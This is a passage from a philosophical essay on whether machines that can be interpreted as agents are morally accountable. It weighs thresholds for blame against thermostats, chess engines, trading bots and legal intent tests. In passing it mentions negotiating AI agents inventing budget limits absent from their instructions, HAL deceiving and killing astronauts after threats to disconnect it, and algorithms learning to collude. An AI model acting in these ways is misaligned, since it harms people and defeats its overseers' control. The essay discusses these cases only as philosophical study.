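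Other critics have attacked the three marks themselves. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012) argues that no level of abstraction is natural, and that the one Floridi and Sanders chose is too artificial and simple to capture morality. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, argues that octopus tentacles have all three marks. Floridi insists that most things aren't agents at any level, and thinks it would be absurd to discuss the accountability of a magnetic strip that holds a kitchen knife. But he gives SmartPaint as an example of an agent because its electrical properties change when vibrations threaten to crack the structure underneath. If the structure is a bridge, the paint can save lives, so by his definition it seems to be a moral agent.

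### Accountability inside a fiction

Another way to make the conclusion harmless is to say that machines are accountable only in a story we tell about them. Fisher, in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI* (2025), compares this to a game in which children jump between cushions because they are pretending the living-room floor is lava. AI agents can be held accountable "according to the fiction", though they aren't really moral agents and can't truly be held accountable. Their developers tell the story by giving each agent its persona, goals and limits, and in some contexts users help. Unlike most fictional characters, an AI agent mostly makes statements that people are meant to take as true, such as an invented motorcyclist's advice on looking after a motorbike.

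Fisher thinks the fiction is useful because it can fill "responsibility gaps", cases where something causes harm and nobody is responsible. Suppose a psychiatrist follows an AI agent's advice and prescribes the wrong drug. If everyone had understood that the agent was a fictional carer, they would have been less likely to treat it as an oracle, and the psychiatrist and the health system would take responsibility for its advice. Fisher also allows the agent itself to be responsible within the fiction, so that there is something to hold to account.

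The psychiatric example is convincing because real people take responsibility. If the fiction instead made the AI agent responsible, the patient would still have nobody to complain to outside the fiction. The people who write the fiction may also benefit from it. *Agents Without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) suggests there may be an incentive to persuade the public that AI models are "agentic", because this can shift blame away from the companies that make them. Fisher can answer that a good fiction must not deceive anyone and can state that the developer is responsible, but a contract or regulation could state that without the fiction.

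Fictionalism doesn't rescue the sufficiency thesis either, since Fisher agrees with the objector that the machines aren't truly accountable. He also rejects the view that behaving like a person is enough for moral status. But fictionalism helps explain why people talk as if machines were accountable, and why they may continue to do so without being mistaken.

### Repair without accountability

Floridi, too, accepts the objector's most important premise, since he says it would be "ridiculous" to praise or blame an artificial agent for its behaviour. He therefore agrees that thermostats and trading bots aren't accountable in the sense the sufficiency thesis uses. A defender who adopts his account can still say that trading bots are accountable, but must mean something nobody had denied and give up the claim that blame is fitting.

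The thin sense might still be worth having if we needed it to deal with harmful machines. Floridi claims that it lets us act against a source of evil without first finding someone to blame. This would be useful when trading algorithms learn to collude and no one is at fault. A regulator should be able to declare the outcome bad and order the owners to retrain or disconnect the algorithms.

But the regulator can do that already. Engineers repair leaking pipes, isolate faulty circuits and scrap unsafe lifts without supposing that any of them is accountable. Floridi himself compares re-engineering a machine to raising a river's banks to prevent a flood, which works without punishing the river or holding it accountable.

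A defender may say that a program that learns needs different treatment from a pipe because it can relearn a bad habit after a repair. That is a good reason to keep monitoring the program and to check its copies, but it is a fact about how the program works, and engineers can act on it without using moral terms. Brey (2014) proposes calling artefacts with moral implications "moral factors" rather than moral agents, so that we can study their part in a harm without implying that they answer for it. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, describes trading bots as autonomous but lacking the kind of agency that would warrant moral responsibility. Both descriptions are compatible with everything Floridi wants to do to a harmful machine. After the trades in 2017, Quoine could correct its passwords and B2C2 could change its fallback price without deciding whether either program was accountable.

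## Whether a threshold can be drawn without being arbitrary

A defender who wants to keep ordinary blame without extending it to thermostats can say that accountability begins only above a threshold of interpretability as an agent. Thermostats are interpretable as agents, but they fall below the threshold. Each therefore has no accountability at all, and a thousand thermostats have none either. This avoids the problem with the degree reply, which gave each thermostat a small amount of accountability that could be added up.

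The defender then has to say what the threshold measures. It could measure interpretability itself, such as how reliably the intentional stance predicts a system, or in how many situations. This keeps the sufficiency thesis nearly intact, because a high enough degree of interpretability would still make a system accountable. But any particular minimum looks arbitrary, since it is hard to see why a system would become blameable when we can predict 80 per cent of what it does, but not when we can predict 79 per cent.

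Alternatively, the threshold could mark some further capacity, such as the ability to respond to moral reasons. That capacity is clearly relevant to blame. But if it makes the difference, the objector is right that interpretability alone is not enough for accountability.

### One belief at a time

People often object to a minimum level of interpretability with a sorites argument, modeled on the puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap. Dennett's series of enriched thermostats can be adapted for this purpose into a row of a million devices. The first is a plain thermostat, the last is as interpretable as an adult human, and each has one more belief than the device before it.

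1. The first device is not accountable.
2. If a device is not accountable, giving it one more belief does not make it accountable.
3. So the millionth device is not accountable.

Each step seems harmless, since nobody would begin to resent a thermostat because it had gained the belief that today is Tuesday. But 999,999 such steps lead to the conclusion that the last device is not accountable, which the defender has to reject. The argument also works in reverse. If taking away one belief never removes accountability, and the last device is accountable, then the thermostat is accountable too.

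Something must be wrong with line 2, because similar reasoning "proves" that nobody ever grows old, since one more second never turns a young person into an old one. Philosophers disagree about what the mistake is. Timothy Williamson holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot know, so one particular second does make someone old. Kit Fine holds that a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise. The boundary falls in different places on different ways of doing this, so we can't point to the step that crosses it. Others hold that truth comes in degrees, and that a tiny amount of it is lost at each step.

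The defender needn't choose between these theories, since all of them allow for clear cases on both sides of a vague boundary. A man of twenty is young and a man of ninety is old, whatever we decide about a man of fifty-five. Similarly, a thermostat could be clearly below the threshold and an adult human clearly above it, with some machines unclear. The objection is therefore weak if it rests only on the fact that nobody can find the exact point.

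However, a threshold works only if everything that belongs above it has more of the measured quantity than everything that belongs below it. Age meets this condition for "old", but reliability doesn't for "accountable". A strong chess engine punishes blunders almost every time, which makes it more reliable than most of your friends are at answering messages. Any reliability cutoff that excluded the engine would also exclude those friends, even though they are accountable.

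A cutoff on breadth does better, because we can predict the engine only at chess and the friends in thousands of situations. But it isn't clear why breadth should matter. The makers of a robot vacuum could add cooking, laundry, shopping and driving until we could predict it as a rational agent in as many situations as we could predict a butler. If the robot can never take in a complaint, even all these additions together don't seem to bring it closer to deserving blame. This is a different problem from the one in the sorites argument, where each step was too small to notice.

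The defender may answer that a robot couldn't do everything a butler does without learning to handle complaints. That may be true, but then breadth would only be a sign of the ability that matters, just as being hard to explain in other terms is.

### What would justify a minimum

Political philosophers have argued for half a century about a similar minimum. They are trying to explain why people are moral equals when the capacities that seem to give them moral status vary from person to person. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls named two such capacities, one for a conception of the good and one for a sense of justice. He held that everyone who has both to a minimum degree is owed justice equally, even if some people have more of them.

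Rawls called this kind of feature a range property and illustrated it with the points inside a circle. In a circle of radius 1 centred at (0, 0), the point (0.1, 0) is much nearer the centre than (0.9, 0), but both are equally inside the circle. Accountability could work the same way, as Fischer and Ravizza think it does.

The circle shows how unequal capacities can support an equal status, but not why being inside it should matter. In *Contingency, arbitrariness, and the basis of moral equality*, Floris (2023) takes up Geoffrey Cupit's question of why passing a threshold should settle our status while anything beyond the minimum counts for nothing. Rawls and Thomas Christiano answer that how far someone is above the minimum is a matter of luck, like a natural talent, and so is morally arbitrary. Floris objects that reaching the minimum is also a matter of luck. If luck makes differences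 above the minimum irrelevant, it should make reaching the minimum irrelevant too.

Christiano also suggests that crossing the minimum changes what kind of being something is, but that differences above it do not. Floris doubts this, because if a person with highly developed moral and intellectual capacities had instead had barely enough to qualify, that would seem a deep change too. He instead bases equality on a moral attitude that is fitting to take towards everyone who has the status.

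Ian Carter's idea of opacity respect gives another reason for ignoring differences above the minimum. Respecting people, on his view, partly means not looking inside them and grading their abilities once those abilities reach the minimum. In *Basic Equality Revisited* (2021), Carter adds that this doesn't require denying that the differences exist. He holds that societies construct status, and that they ought to base it on the range property and not directly on the varying capacities underneath.

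Opacity respect is a plausible reason for treating accountable people alike, but it is less useful for deciding which machines are accountable. Engineers routinely look inside machines and grade them, and measuring a chess engine's strength isn't disrespectful to it. Opacity respect would forbid this only for a machine that had already reached the minimum, so we can't use it to determine the minimum.

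Some thresholds need much less defence. If a bridge has a weight limit of 7.5 tonnes, every vehicle under the limit has the range property of being light enough, and the driver of a three-tonne van has no better claim to cross than the driver of a seven-tonne lorry. Cupit's question is easy to answer here, because the bridge will hold either vehicle. The exact figure is partly a convention, since the engineers allowed a safety margin and probably rounded the result, but it isn't arbitrary, because a heavy enough vehicle would bring the bridge down.

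A minimum for accountability could have a similar justification. To blame someone is to make a demand of them, and there is little point in making demands of something that can't understand them. Someone who can understand a complaint and act on it is a fitting target for blame. A greater ability to do so may affect how much blame they deserve, as Coates and Swenson hold, but they don't need it to be a fitting target.

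It is hard to find anything comparable that becomes possible once a system is interpretable enough. When a system becomes more predictable as an agent, this mainly helps whoever is trying to predict it. There may well be a point at which the intentional stance becomes worth the effort, and that would be a good threshold for using the stance. But people playing against chess computers reached that point decades ago, so it would not be a good threshold for accountability.

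### Setting the bar low

Some philosophers of technology think thresholds do more harm than good. In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) criticise what they call threshold accounts of agency, which set strict conditions, usually modelled on adult human psychology, and deny that anything that fails them is an agent. Such accounts have trouble with dolphins, infants and people with certain cognitive disabilities. They also make it harder to work out which human to blame. After a crash in which a Tesla was driving itself, we need to separate the car's decisions from the driver's before we can say how far the driver or the developers were at fault.

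Anti-lock brakes, a simpler example, release and reapply the pressure on each wheel too quickly for the driver to be aware of it, so we can't hold the driver morally responsible for each adjustment. Symons and Abumusab prefer to describe how much agency a machine has, of what kind, and where. A self-driving car may have a lot of agency on an open motorway, less in a crowded city, and almost none when an ambulance needs to pass and everyone else is relying on local custom. Pedestrians in Lisbon might expect the car to drive partly onto the pavement, which might alarm pedestrians in San Francisco.

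Their approach draws on earlier work about much simpler agents. In *The emergence of systematicity in minimally cognitive agents*, Calvo, Martín and Symons (2013) wanted to explain how intelligent behaviour could emerge in living things without language, including plants. They suggest that we need something like the intentional stance to understand how a wolf stalks its prey, but not how its stomach digests it. Plants fall somewhere in between. The stilt palm grows new roots towards the sunlight and lets the old ones die. In time-lapse film, a vine reaches for a surface, tests it, withdraws if it is unsuitable and tries again slightly to one side. Calvo and colleagues deliberately set a low threshold for minimal cognition, requiring only an ability to move and an organised system linking sensation to movement.

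Even a low threshold excludes some things. For minimal agency, Symons and Abumusab borrow three conditions from Barandiaran and colleagues (2009). A system must be distinct from its surroundings, be able to alter its own interaction with them, and regulate what it does by some norm. A gliding bird meets these conditions, because it keeps adjusting its flight, and a drifting cloud doesn't. Symons and Abumusab have moved the threshold to suit their purpose, which is to study what artefacts do in society. That seems reasonable, and it suggests that we can't tell whether a threshold is arbitrary until we know what it is for.

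They also don't object to a threshold for accountability. They take no position on whether moral agency requires one, and they accept that it is right, in debates about moral responsibility, to ask whether an artefact meets the threshold for being responsible. In their view an agent is either morally responsible for an action or not, even if it shares the responsibility with others. Someone can therefore agree with their whole account of degrees of agency and still think that no machine meets the threshold for blame. For example, nobody would resent anti-lock brakes for a skid, even if the brakes have a modest kind of agency.

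### Interpretable as the right kind of agent

A defender can accept that the threshold marks a further capacity but deny that this is a concession. We find out whether someone responds to moral reasons by interpreting what they say and do. On Dennett's theory, interpretation is more than evidence of beliefs, and the same should hold for this capacity. Some of his extra conditions for personhood fit this pattern, since we use the intentional stance to find out whether something has beliefs about its own beliefs. The thesis then becomes that a system is accountable if it is interpretable as an agent of the right kind.

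The thesis is incomplete. If "the right kind" just means the kind that is accountable, it is true but useless. Its defender has to name the capacity without mentioning accountability and explain why that capacity matters.

Even a finished version would be a different thesis. Suppose someone claims that anyone who has passed an exam is fit to practise medicine. A critic points out that this includes people who have only passed a driving test, and the claimant replies that the exam must be a medical one. The corrected claim is much better and still relies on exams, but it now makes fitness to practise depend on knowledge of medicine. The defender will object that there is more to knowing medicine than passing exams, whereas there is nothing more to having a capacity than being interpretable as having it. But even if there were nothing more to knowing medicine than passing medical exams, the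 subject of the exams would still matter. Two people could have passed equally many exams with equally good marks, and only the one whose exams were in medicine would be fit to practise.

The original thesis claimed that interpretation settles what a system believes and wants, and that acting on beliefs and desires is enough for accountability. The revised thesis keeps the first claim but drops the second, which is the one the thermostat, chess engine and trading bot examples were meant to challenge. The revision therefore concedes the overgeneration objection, even if it improves the theory.

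The revised thesis is still controversial because it implies that a machine could be accountable without being conscious, as long as the best interpretation of its behaviour credited it with the right capacity. Kenneth Himma and Carissa Véliz would reject this as firmly as the original thesis. Himma, whom Symons and Abumusab discuss, argues that only conscious things can be agents, and Véliz argues that moral agents must be conscious.

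The revision also has some of the original's problems. The Martians' puppets could be interpreted as morally sensitive agents just as well as the rest of us can. An interpreter can also find a moral capacity too easily. A hospital's booking program might move urgent patients to the front of the queue, and a receptionist could predict its behavior quite well by supposing that it cares about the sickest people. To exclude the program, the defender has to require more responsiveness than this, which again raises the question of how much is enough.

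A threshold is easier to draw this time because we know what the capacity is for. We can ask whether the program would respond to a need its designers hadn't listed, or to a complaint that its ranking was unfair. If it would respond to neither, we have a reason to say it falls short. Some programs may still be borderline, but we would know that our doubt was about whether they respond to such needs and complaints.

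### Lines drawn by law

Lawmakers often draw sharp lines through capacities that develop gradually. Courts in England and Wales can convict a child of ten, while German courts can't convict anyone under fourteen, though nobody thinks that children mature earlier in England and Wales. Courts need a rule that they can apply to everyone, and a child's date of birth is much easier to establish than a child's understanding.

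A defender could say that a minimum level of interpretability would be a convention, like the minimum age of criminal responsibility. But an age limit is tolerable because it stands in for the maturity to see that an act is wrong and to behave accordingly. German law makes this explicit by holding defendants aged fourteen to seventeen criminally responsible only if they were mature enough to do both. So people can reasonably disagree about whether the limit should be ten or fourteen, but a limit of two or forty would be absurd.

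The age limits are unlikely to be a proxy for interpretability. Parents can use a four-year-old's beliefs and desires to predict what the child will do in a wide range of situations. If interpretability were what counted, we could hold children accountable before they started school.

Lawyers have also begun to ask when a machine's conduct should count as intentional. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, treat legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, and not as a report on anyone's inner life. They propose that courts weigh five factors:

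- **Autonomy and initiative.** The system chooses its own means or strategies, instead of carrying out predefined instructions.
- **Goal persistence.** It adapts to obstacles and keeps pursuing the same objective.
- **Inducement of reliance.** Its design predictably leads people to trust it or become attached to it.
- **Opacity.** Even its designers can't meaningfully explain or reconstruct its behaviour.
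- **Deployment context.** It works in a risky field, such as finance or healthcare, or with vulnerable people. This lowers the threshold for calling its conduct intentional.

They support the first two factors with two experiments. In one, an AI agent had to build a working web server with a login system while the researchers introduced failures such as missing software and permission errors. In fifty trials, the agent rarely just repeated a failed command, and it never changed its objective. In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times and reached agreement every time. These agents also invented budget limits that weren't in their instructions.

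The experiments are good evidence that these agents can find their own means to a goal. Their perfect record of sticking to the goal is less informative because a thermostat would match it, though a thermostat can't try another method when the first one fails.

Gervais and Nay contrast modern AI with older rule-based software, but their test has no fixed weights or pass mark. Here is how four of the devices discussed so far might fare:

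| Factor | Thermostat in a care home | Modern chess engine | B2C2's trading bot | Traders that learn to collude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | No | Yes | Slight | Yes |
| Goal persistence | Slight | Yes | Slight | Yes |
| Inducement of reliance | No | Slight | No | No |
| Opacity | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Risky context | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, in a real market |

The test probably excludes the thermostat and B2C2's bot, although both are used where mistakes can harm people. The chess engine does well on the factors that concern its own behaviour, and the main point against it is that its mistakes don't harm anyone. The learning traders do well enough on the test for a court to treat their collusion as intentional, at least for some purposes.

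Gervais and Nay would accept all of this, because they want the result to vary with the purpose. The same system might meet the threshold for intent in tort law, which deals with civil wrongs such as negligence, and fail to meet it in criminal law. Either way, the responsibility goes to the people who built, deployed or used the system. Lowering the threshold in a hospital makes sense if the effect is that a negligent company pays, but not if the question is whether to resent the software, since moving a program from a chess club to a hospital can't make it deserve blame. Gervais and Nay oppose attributing criminal intent to AI systems, because punishment presupposes something that we can blame in a morally meaningful way, and they don't think AI systems qualify.

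## What could set the threshold

A threshold for accountability has to be a capacity that makes blame appropriate, and adding such a requirement means giving up the original sufficiency thesis. Philosophers have proposed several candidates, including the ability to do wrong, attitudes about one's own attitudes, responsiveness to moral reasons, ill will or a lack of good will, and the ability to take up a complaint. A successful candidate would exclude thermostats and trading bots, include ordinary adults, and help explain why blaming those adults makes sense. It would also have to be observable in behaviour, since the defender wants interpretation to settle who is accountable.

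### Being able to do wrong

In 1996 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the first game of their match. Dennett credits the computer rather than its designers, because they didn't find the winning moves, just as Kasparov's teachers didn't find his when he came back to win the match. However, Dennett doesn't think Deep Blue could deserve blame, because cheating is "literally unthinkable" to it and it has no other way to misbehave in chess.

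In criminal law, a guilty mind usually means having a certain purpose or belief. It doesn't require any particular feeling, so Dennett thinks Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, could be guilty of a crime. He thinks Deep Blue's purposes and beliefs are too skeletal for guilt, but it is hard to say what they lack if we look only at the chessboard. The gap is easier to see away from the board, because a grandmaster might throw a game to save a life or keep a promise, and we might blame one who refused.

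We can easily test whether a system is able to do wrong by listing what it can do and asking whether any of it would be wrong if a person did it. But many simple machines pass this test. In 1981 a malfunctioning robot arm at a Kawasaki factory in Japan pushed a repairman against a machine that crushed him. The arm was able to kill someone, just as the landlord's thermostat was able to chill a tenant, so both pass.

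We could require the wrong act to be among the options that the system itself compares. Suppose a programmer adds an illegal move to the ones Deep Blue considers, such as putting its captured queen back on the board. The move would score very well, and Deep Blue would play it at every opportunity. This would meet the requirement, but Deep Blue would represent cheating only as a very strong move and still couldn't tell that it was wrong.

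This candidate also leaves people out. A patient who is temporarily paralyzed and can't act at all can't do anything wrong, but we wouldn't class the patient with thermostats. Like the hermit who only plays chess, the patient still has the standing to be blamed for wrongdoing but lacks the opportunity to do wrong.

### Attitudes about one's own attitudes

Dennett says Deep Blue would need beliefs about its beliefs and desires about its desires before it could be morally responsible. It already monitors itself a little, since it never searches the same line of play twice, but that is a fixed policy. It can't discuss the themes in its own play, or examine and criticise the settings it uses to judge positions. Dennett thinks adding these abilities would make it teachable and a radically different sort of agent.

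HAL, the computer in *2001*, seems to have these abilities. When HAL says that it has never seen anything quite like this before, it is noticing that something is new, not just reacting in a new way. The same abilities make deception possible. HAL says it is very enthusiastic about the mission, and Dennett points out that it could be insincere about this only if it were also able to mean it.

Attitudes about attitudes bear on accountability because an agent that can't consider its own desires can't decide that one of them is bad. But Wilson objects that, on Dennett's theory, we ascribe these attitudes, like any others, because doing so is useful to us. An opponent may predict a good chess machine better by supposing that it wants her to believe it is following a plan when it isn't. The machine would then have the layered intentions that Dennett requires for communication, and on Wilson's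 reading it would meet all of Dennett's conditions for being a person. However, Dennett recommends ascribing the simplest attitudes that account for behaviour, and we may be able to predict an adult with very fixed habits without ascribing any attitudes about attitudes.

Dennett's later emphasis on flexible self-criticism deals with the bluffing machine fairly well, because the machine can't reconsider its habit of bluffing. But an agent could review its desires thoroughly and still judge them only by how much money they made.

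### Moral concepts and moral reasons

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a moral agent must have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand them. Toddlers act on purpose but lack moral concepts, so they don't qualify. Cash machines and simple chatbots don't qualify either.

Having a concept plausibly means being able to combine it freely with other concepts. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute. Someone who has the concept of moral wrongness should be able to tell cruelty from a breach of etiquette.

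Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. Suppose Aleks can take a quick route home, on which he would injure a bystander, or a slower, harmless one. First, he has to notice that the injury is morally relevant. Then he has to treat it as a reason against taking the quick route. Finally, he has to be able to change his route because of it, and to choose differently if the reasons were different. For moral understanding, he also has to be able to follow an explanation of why the injury matters, give one in his own words, and reach the right conclusion about a similar case that nobody has explained to him.

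These abilities are more precise criteria than Sullins's condition that a robot should seem to understand its duty. We can change one morally relevant fact at a time and see whether the decision changes, then change irrelevant facts and see whether it stays the same.

Semler argues that none of this requires consciousness. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, and we can think about other people's pain without feeling it. Semler imagines a being that works exactly as a human does but has no experiences. If it harms someone, knows and can explain why this was wrong, and offers compensation, Semler sees no good reason to deny that it is responsible. Semler concedes that the argument is partly speculative, because nothing we know of has moral understanding without consciousness, and that it won't persuade people whose theories of responsibility are based on emotion.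 Semler also rejects Véliz's 2021 claim that a moral agent needs at least some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. If Véliz is right, no behavioural test can establish accountability unless it also establishes consciousness.

We also have to decide how responsive an agent must be. If responsibility required always acting on good enough reasons, nobody could be blamed for giving in to temptation. But requiring only that an agent would act on some reason or other would be too lenient. A shoplifter who would put the goods back if the shop's clock had stopped, but not for any other reason, would count as responsive enough. As *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* explains, Fischer and Ravizza call this the "problem of strange patterns". Under their solution, an agent must recognise reasons in a pattern that makes sense, but needs only a weak ability to act on them.

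Glenn, Focquaert and Raine (2015) note that in this theory an agent must respond to moral reasons as well as prudential ones. This requirement excludes trading bots, which respond to prices and costs but not to the fact that a trade would ruin someone. It also seems to exclude psychopaths, or at least to reduce their responsibility.

Psychopaths show how hard it can be to detect responsiveness to moral reasons from behaviour. Many can say that murder is wrong, but they also lie and manipulate, so we can't simply take their word for it. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, describes giving prisoners a task that measures whether a word such as "murder" automatically triggers a negative response. Such words did so in prisoners who scored low on psychopathy, but much less or not at all in those who scored high. The high scorers still responded normally to unpleasant things that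 weren't moral wrongs. The responses took less than a second and were hard to fake. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but don't appreciate them, and so aren't accountable, even though what they do reflects their characters. Baxter, in *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath*, also denies that they are responsible.

Semler is less sure. Psychopaths may understand morality and just be bad at acting on it, which would make them bad moral agents rather than beings outside morality. The prisoners' results don't settle this, because a missing automatic reaction might reflect a lack of understanding or only a lack of emotion. The same test wouldn't work on machines either. A program with a list of unpleasant words could react to "murder" in a fraction of a second without understanding anything about it.

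*Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) raises a further problem for Fischer and Ravizza. They can accept a weak ability to act on reasons because they assume that anyone who can act on one good reason can act on others. The paper argues that psychopathy suggests there are at least two systems for recognising reasons and at least two for acting on them. If so, a psychopath who would stop for a policeman may not be able to stop for a victim's sake. Similarly, a bot that reliably responds to fees may have no way to respond to moral reasons.

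Requiring responsiveness to moral reasons can also exclude too many people. Dennett points out that we don't excuse male chauvinists who can't see women as people. If accountability for an act required someone to recognise the particular reasons against it, bigots would escape blame because of their bigotry. A better requirement is a general ability to recognise moral reasons, which most bigots show in how they treat people they respect.

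### A lack of good will

Blame responds to the quality of people's will. *Attitudes, Reactive* (Mason, 2013) lists indifference alongside good and ill will. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) argues that some machines can lack good will too.

Altehenger and colleagues compare Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit, with Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose only goal is to maximise profit. Each finds a man lying in a dark, narrow lane. Stopping or turning round would take time, and no one would find out if the taxi ran him over. Each calculates that driving on would be most profitable, and drives on. Travis is plainly ruthless, and Altehenger and colleagues think we should say the same of Tesber.

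They rely on a theory by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, in which caring about something means desiring it for its own sake. An agent is blameworthy if such a desire for something bad, or the lack of such a desire for something good, explains its conduct. To apply this to Tesber, they first argue that machines can have desires. On one view, to desire something is to tend to do whatever one believes will bring it about, and Tesber has such tendencies. On another, what an agent desires depends on what its learning system treats as a reward. If Louis's dance partner smiles when he steps correctly, and the smile makes him more likely to repeat the step, then he desires smiles. Machines that learn from rewards can have desires in this sense too. Whether machines can have desires is in much doubt only on the view that desires are dispositions to have feelings.

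They then have to show that what Tesber lacks explains what it did. Crops can fail because the rains didn't come, but it would be silly to say they failed because aliens didn't bring eternal life to Earth, even if eternal life would have saved them. The difference is that rain was a realistic possibility. Similarly, Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire not to kill people, and it would then have stopped. According to Altehenger and colleagues, a dog or a toddler could not easily have had such a sophisticated desire, so its absence doesn't explain what they do.

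This test is a strange way to exclude toddlers. It makes a machine easier to blame because somebody could have programmed it differently, although that seems a better reason to blame the programmer. It may also exclude psychopaths. If biology makes concern for others as hard for them to attain as it is for toddlers, then its absence doesn't explain their cruelty either, yet Altehenger and colleagues cite several philosophers who think psychopaths are blameworthy in the relevant sense. The test also applies only to missing desires. A four-year-old who smashes her brother's toy because she wants to hurt him has a bad desire, so she may count as blameworthy regardless of what else she could easily have wanted.

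B2C2's trading bot might also count. Its programmer could have added a rule against exploiting desperate buyers. If following such a rule amounts to desiring something good, the rule's absence helps explain the trades. To exclude the bot, we have to insist that the desire involve a proper concept of harm or exploitation, which brings back the requirement of moral concepts.

Altehenger and colleagues can accept some of these results because they mean only attributability blame, which is a negative judgement of the agent's character combined with disapproval of what it did, without resentment or punishment. They say that even if toddlers and some animals turned out to be blameworthy in this sense, it wouldn't be a decisive objection. Blaming a machine could still express protest, show our values, or start a conversation with other people about what happened. But their argument then doesn't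 establish accountability, which requires more than attributability.

They also consider the objection that robots are like manipulated people, because engineers chose their goals. They answer that Travis would be ruthless even if a scientist had tampered with his brain. They seem right that he would be ruthless, but it is much less clear whether he would deserve resentment.

Ill will has a simpler fault as a threshold. Kind people don't show it, yet they are accountable all the time, even when they have done nothing wrong. Otto, who forgot to order an evacuation when the red light flashed, may have cared a good deal about his colleagues and still be to blame, though someone who bases blame on quality of will might say that he can't have cared enough. What someone wants usually affects whether they deserve blame for a particular act, but it doesn't make them a being we can blame at all.

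### Taking up a complaint

In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson contrasted resentment with an objective attitude, in which we see a person as someone to manage, treat or train. We take this attitude mainly toward people who can't take part in ordinary relationships. Very young children, for example, wouldn't understand the demand that blame expresses.

Taking up a complaint involves understanding the objection, seeing what was wrong with one's own conduct, and changing it for that reason. To test whether a system does this, we could make a justified complaint of a kind its designers hadn't anticipated, then see whether its behaviour improves in similar cases we didn't mention. We should also make some unjustified complaints, because a system that gives in to every objection isn't taking up complaints in this sense.

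Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, develops a related idea into a more general test. Being committed to a norm includes being ready to accept criticism for breaking it and to try to do better. It doesn't require perfect obedience, since we blame people precisely when they break norms, and something can obey a norm without being committed to it. To find out whether a system is committed to a goal, Fleig-Goldstein proposes changing its limitations, for example by giving it less time, more memory or misleading information. If the system adapts and keeps doing as well as its new limitations allow, it has what the paper calls a meta-reflective capacity toward that goal, and therefore a commitment to it.

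Commitments can vary in strength. One vegan eats meat when a restaurant has nothing else, another holds out until she is starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. One system is more committed than another if it gives way in only some of the conditions in which the other does. We can't always rank two systems this way. If one vegan gives in only to hunger and another only to avoid offending a host, neither is more committed.

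Fleig-Goldstein accepts that the test for commitment is permissive. A toaster that fetched bread, ordered more when it ran out and kept toasting when unplugged would be committed to making toast. A chess engine that searches well with whatever time it has would be committed to winning. Even a stream that flows around obstacles might have a very weak commitment to flowing downhill. These commitments don't make any of them a responsible agent, because responsibility requires strong enough commitments to the relevant norms. Fleig-Goldstein thinks society has to decide how strong.

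Where to set the threshold depends on what causes the failures. Suppose a driver misses a speed-limit sign. We might excuse her if she had to watch a car that was overtaking dangerously. If she missed it because she was upset about work, she deserves a ticket. If she keeps driving drunk, we may decide that she isn't competent to drive at all. Fleig-Goldstein suggests asking mainly how far someone could have overcome the limitation, and expects this to be harder to judge for machines because their limitations are often unlike ours.

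A test based on adapting to limitations can fail to show whether someone is able to take up a complaint. A fraudster who keeps every small promise so that victims will trust him with their savings might go on keeping them even when that is very difficult. By Fleig-Goldstein's standard, he would have a real commitment to keeping small promises, as part of a larger commitment to deceiving people. To find out whether he could take up a victim's complaint, we would have to see what he did when keeping his word no longer benefited him.

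Fleig-Goldstein's account also rules out agents who are competent but beyond redemption, because it treats a persistent failure to improve as a lack of capacity. This seems to excuse some of the worst people. A crime boss may understand what his victims' families are saying, be able to change, and decide not to. We might lock him up either way, but it would be odd to call him incompetent. It is better to require the ability to revise than actual revision, and to accept evidence of that ability from other parts of the agent's life, such as how the crime boss responds when his daughter complains.

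HAL seems able to respond to a complaint. Dennett says that thinking for oneself requires being open to persuasion and new evidence, and asks whether HAL's training might have destroyed this ability, as brainwashing can. He also considers whether HAL killed the astronauts because it was insane, or acted under duress because they had threatened to disconnect it. We would consider the same kinds of plea for a person, but nobody would offer them for a thermostat, because it isn't the sort of thing that needs excusing.

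### Comparing the candidates

The table applies the five candidates to six cases. The only requirement in the first row is that a system can do something that would be wrong if a person did it.

| Candidate | Thermostat | Chess engine | Trading bot | Child of four | Psychopath | Corporation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can do wrong | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attitudes about its own attitudes | No | Only if we read bluffs generously | No | Some | Yes | Yes, in its reviews of policy |
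| Responds to moral reasons | No | No | No | A little | Disputed | Yes, through its members |
| Can show ill will or lack good will | No | No | Perhaps | Yes, when spiteful | Yes | Yes |
| Can take up a complaint | No | No | No | Partly, with help | Disputed | Yes, if it has working procedures |

Responding to moral reasons and taking up complaints are the best candidates for the threshold, because they exclude all three machines. They also fit how we treat children, since we expect more of a four-year-old as she gets better at both.

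Neither ability is enough without the other. Someone can't see what is wrong with having hurt a person without some grasp of why hurting people is wrong, and it would be useless to blame someone who knew all about moral reasons but could never apply them to their own conduct. The other candidates are less suited to setting a threshold. Being able to do wrong provides the occasion for blame, attitudes about one's own attitudes are part of what it takes to revise one's conduct, and ill will affects whether a particular act deserves blame.

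Psychopaths' accountability remains disputed under both criteria, partly because we don't know enough about what they understand and partly because philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires feeling. We would have to settle that disagreement before we could use a threshold to say confidently whether psychopaths are accountable.

Corporations are a useful comparison because they aren't conscious as wholes. Semler leaves open whether they are moral agents but says that if they aren't, their lack of consciousness isn't the reason. A firm can investigate a complaint, admit that a policy was unfair and replace it. It acts through people who could each take up the complaint themselves, so a sceptic can say that we are holding those people accountable rather than the firm. Still, we can distinguish a firm that deals with complaints from one that only files them.

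### A trading bot with a rule-checker

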